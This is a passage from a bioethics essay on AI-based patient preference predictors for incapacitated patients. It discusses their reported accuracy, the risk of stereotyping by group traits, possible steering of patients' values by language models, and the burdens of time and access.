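All these methods need a patient who can answer. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with S, a 26-year-old woman whose heart stopped at home. Six months later she is in a persistent vegetative state and depends on tube feeding. Her husband and her parents disagree strongly about whether she would want the feeding to continue, and she left no advance directive, a document recording what treatment a person would want. Most people don't write one, according to *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?*, and existing directives often don't cover what happens.

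Doctors then usually turn to a surrogate, often a close relative. In many countries the surrogate's task is substituted judgement, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. If nobody can tell, the usual fallback is the patient's best interests. But *Paediatric Preference Prediction* reports that a systematic review found surrogates get the patient's wishes wrong about a third of the time.

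*Artificial intelligence and medical futility* makes the stronger claim that surrogates are no more reliable than chance. This is hard to reconcile with the review, because random guessing would be wrong half the time on a yes-or-no question. Earp and colleagues are more careful, describing surrogates as only slightly better than chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best. Surrogates probably do well on easy questions, where nearly everyone wants the same thing, and badly on preference-sensitive ones.

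One reason may be that people project their own wishes. Psychiatric News' *Personal Values Affect Decisions About Life-Sustaining Care for Older Patients* (2026) describes a study by Lauren Hersch Nicholas and colleagues in which nearly 6,000 people read about an unconscious 85-year-old. Those who would want life-sustaining treatment for themselves were more likely to recommend it for the patient. Overall, 39.8% endorsed it for a patient with normal cognition and 21.5% for one with dementia. Even when the patient had left a directive requesting treatment, dementia lowered support by 18.6 percentage points. The cases were invented, lacked the strain of a real decision, and gave no odds of survival. Still, some respondents seem to have substituted their own weights for the patient's, as Clara's doctor did.

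Patients' preferences can also change. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30% of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably, so no relative or program could be expected to predict every patient's preferences correctly.

### Predicting from people like the patient

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a patient preference predictor. Researchers would ask a large sample of the public what treatment they would want in various situations, and record facts about each person. *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* lists characteristics that correlate with treatment preferences, including age, gender, ethnicity, marital status, education and religion. A statistical model would then use the answers of similar people to estimate what an unconscious patient would want. If 80% of women similar to the patient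 said they would refuse tube feeding, the model would estimate an 80% chance that she would refuse it.

Wendler doesn't want the prediction to be final. In an example that Kusterbeck reports, the doctor tells a relative that the tool predicts the patient would refuse dialysis, and that the team will follow the prediction unless the relative has reason to think otherwise. A relative who had discussed dialysis with the patient could overrule it, and one who had no idea what the patient wanted would not have to decide alone. But the prediction becomes the default, so a shy or exhausted relative may not challenge it when it is wrong.

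*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) presented the first working patient preference predictor. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used demographic data, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added details of the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6%.

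That result is real but modest. If 65% of the participants wanted resuscitation, a rule that always predicted "yes" would be right 65% of the time without knowing anything about them. The test also covered only one question, which healthy and sick people answered in a survey rather than in a hospital. *Patient preference predictors revisited* argues that such tools have not been brought into practice because their design ignores the setting, the timing and the patient's relationships. Its example is a severe brain injury, where families must decide quickly and the outlook keeps changing.

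### Predicting from the patient's own words

Earp and colleagues, who include Rid and Wendler, propose a personalised version, the P4. They would further train a large language model on material by or about the patient, such as emails, medical records, questionnaire answers and recorded conversations with doctors. The model would predict which treatment she would want, how sure she would be, and how far she would want her family involved. In principle, it might predict that S would want tube feeding even if most women like her would not.

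Nobody has yet published a full test of this design. In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (2026), Earp and colleagues cite an experiment in which language models simulated 1,052 people based on two-hour interviews about their lives. The models matched people's answers to a social survey about 85% as consistently as the people repeated their own answers two weeks later. Earp and colleagues think something like 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates achieve. But the 85% is relative to people's own consistency, while surrogate accuracy is the percentage of guesses that are correct. If people repeated 80% of their own answers, the models matched 0.85 × 80%, or 68%, which is about as often as relatives guess correctly. The survey also wasn't about medical treatment.

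Sim, Quek and colleagues (2025), in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*, asked 15 people aged 40 and over in Singapore to train a GPT-4o-based agent to make resuscitation decisions for them. Six of the 15 could not name a person they would trust with the task. The participants worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives in dispute, and agreed with the agent's decisions 86.7% of the time. They interacted with the agent during the scenarios, so some of the agreement may have come from people adopting its answers. With 15 participants and no independent record of their wishes, the experiment is better evidence of how such a tool might feel to use than of its accuracy.

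Marchegiani (2026) poses a dilemma for this idea in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*. If S once wrote to a friend about tube feeding, her family can read the message with its date and context. Training removes that context, so a model may treat a joke or an old opinion as a considered view. If S never wrote anything relevant, the model relies on patterns from its general training. It then makes the same kind of guess as the population-based predictor, but the guess looks personal.

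Marchegiani would instead have software search the patient's messages and records and return the relevant passages word for word, sorted into those for and against a treatment, for relatives and doctors to interpret. This is easier to check than a prediction and less likely to mislead. The dilemma doesn't quite cover every case, though, because evidence can lie between a plain statement and nothing at all. A hundred remarks about independence, hospitals and an uncle's stroke might together show what S would want, even if none would alone. A model could be better than a tired family at combining them, but this hasn't been tested.

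Starke and Jox, who later worked on the Swiss predictor, object that respecting a person means understanding the reasons behind her preferences, and that a language model can't do this. Earp and colleagues reply that knowing whether a grandfather would refuse treatment is useful even if nobody knows why. That seems right for deciding his treatment, but telling a value from a mistake requires knowing the reasons. If he refused a treatment because he misunderstood it, as Frank misunderstood stents, an accurate predictor would repeat his error. In response to another critic, Earp and colleagues agree that a predictor should aim to capture the patient's deeper values and not every choice she would have made. For example, if a patient would have refused a drip only because she was terrified of needles, the team should not withhold medicine from her once she is unconscious.

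### Prediction and stereotyping

Using a patient's age, sex or religion to guess what she wants looks much like the stereotyping a fair system should avoid. Nadia's doctor treated her differently because of her group, and a predictor that recommends less treatment for patients of one religion than for those of another seems to do the same.

One objection to such guesses is that they fail people who differ from the majority. If 80% of women like S would refuse tube feeding and the hospital follows the majority, its decision will always go against the wishes of the other 20%. A person who has broken with the views of her community is the most likely to have a decision made against her wishes. Some philosophers also object to the kind of evidence used. S would never have reasoned that she should refuse because other young women do, so they think a decision made for that reason isn't hers, even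 if it matches her wishes.

Data about groups can also preserve an injustice. *Algorithmic Fairness in AI Surrogates for End-of-Life Decision-Making* (2025) reports that Black and Hispanic patients in the United States are less likely than white patients to have a do-not-resuscitate order, partly because of cultural differences and partly because of historical mistrust. A model trained on these orders would predict a wish for resuscitation in either case. Some of those patients might have preferred comfort care if they had trusted the hospital not to abandon them. Medical records also tend to contain less about the preferences of marginalised patients, so the model would have the weakest evidence about the people it could harm most.

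Leaving such traits out isn't neutral either, because it can impose the majority's wishes on a minority. Suppose 90% of a population belongs to one religion and 10% to another, and 70% of the majority but only 30% of the minority want resuscitation. Across the whole population 66% want it, so a predictor that ignores religion outputs "yes" for everyone and is wrong about 70% of the minority. One that uses religion outputs "no" for the minority and is wrong about 30% of them.

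Estimating what Nadia wants is also morally different from counting her benefit at a third of its worth. A fair predictor is designed to estimate her own B and H, whereas her doctor cared less about them. The alternative to a statistical guess is often a guess by a relative or doctor, who may rely on the same traits without anyone noticing. Researchers can at least measure a program's errors and compare them between groups.

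These replies justify using group traits only as a last resort. They fail for any patient who can answer for herself, since asking her is more accurate and more respectful. They are also weak if the family has good evidence of what she thought. Without such evidence, a prediction from a survey of informed people seems better than one from hospital records, because survey respondents at least said what they wanted. The family should know that the prediction describes people like her, and how often it is wrong for her group. Average accuracy isn't enough, because a predictor that is right 70% of the time overall could still be worse than a coin flip for a small minority. The direction of the errors matters too, since a patient who dies without a treatment she wanted can't correct the mistake.

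Some people would object to such predictions no matter how accurate they were. Earp and colleagues therefore include how a decision is made among the things a patient can have preferences about. A clinic could ask a patient about this in advance, when it asks who should speak for her.

### Helping patients form values without steering them

A patient who can speak may still not know what she wants, and a program that asks good questions can help her work it out. The ethicists Allen, Levy and Wilkinson warn, in a passage that Basu quotes, that language models may interfere with this process by "subtly steering patients toward certain value hierarchies". A misleading question distorts Clara's report of her view if she already has a settled one, but if she is still forming it, the program may help create the view that it then records as hers.

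Suppose a program asks Clara how important it is to live as long as possible, gives examples of patients who were glad they chose the stronger treatment, and asks about side effects last. By then she may sincerely put survival first. The program recommends course A, which fits her stated values. This would count as a success on a test of whether patients' treatments match their values, like the one Debrabander and Mertes proposed for Watson for Oncology.

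Doctors, leaflets and relatives also influence patients' choices, and a patient who gets no help is left with her first impression, which may come from an advertisement. However, a widely used model with a default leaning, like those Basu measured, could push patients across a whole country in the same direction.

Trials can easily confuse helping patients decide with steering them. In *Impact of Large Language Model-Generated versus Clinician-Generated Advice on Resuscitation Preferences*, Yu, He and colleagues set out to test whether a model's advice changes the preferences of patients with advanced cancer at least as effectively as a clinician's. A changed preference may mean that a patient has understood her prognosis, or that the advice pushed her. To tell these apart, researchers would also have to measure what patients understood and whether they still held the new preference later.

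Researchers could test for steering without knowing patients' true values. They could randomly assign similar patients to two programs, or to one program that asks its questions in two different orders. If one group puts survival first much more often than the other, at least one version is influencing its patients. The test would miss any influence that both versions share, so it should also include a group that has ordinary conversations with doctors. The program could also show each patient how her answers led to the recommendation and let her change them.

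### Time and access

Finding out what patients want takes time that clinics may not have. Fusiak, Wolkenstein and Hoffmann describe detailed assessments of preferences as potentially time-consuming and inconsistent, and look to computer-supported methods instead. A computer saves the doctor time, but the patient still has to answer the questions, and 28 questions about hypothetical treatments are a lot for someone in pain. Patients who read poorly, need an interpreter or have no private place to use a screen will give less reliable answers. If the program then falls back on its default, these patients will get recommendations based on somebody else's values more often than other patients do.

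Personalised predictors could widen the gap, because they work best for people who leave a long written record and have relatives who know where to find it. Using private messages also raises the question of who may read them. Earp and colleagues would ask for permission in advance where possible and run the model on local computers, so that the data needn't leave the hospital. They admit that no one has yet done a formal cost-benefit analysis.

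Critics would rather spend the money on advance directives, which let people state their wishes themselves. Earp and colleagues answer that decades of campaigns have persuaded few people to write them, and cite a review that found no evidence that advance care planning makes treatment more likely to match patients' goals. The two approaches can work together. Ballantyne and Style suggest that a predictor could draft a directive for the patient to correct while she is still well. Fixing a wrong guess at that stage would take her a few minutes and could prevent an unwanted treatment.

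A system can also save time by asking only questions whose answers could change its advice. For Clara, it only needs to establish whether w is above or below 0.2. Her doctor could ask whether she would accept an extra 5 in 100 chance of the cancer returning to avoid a 25 in 100 chance of numb hands. When every plausible set of weights would lead to the same recommendation, the system doesn't need to ask for numbers, which leaves more time for patients who need an interpreter or a longer conversation.
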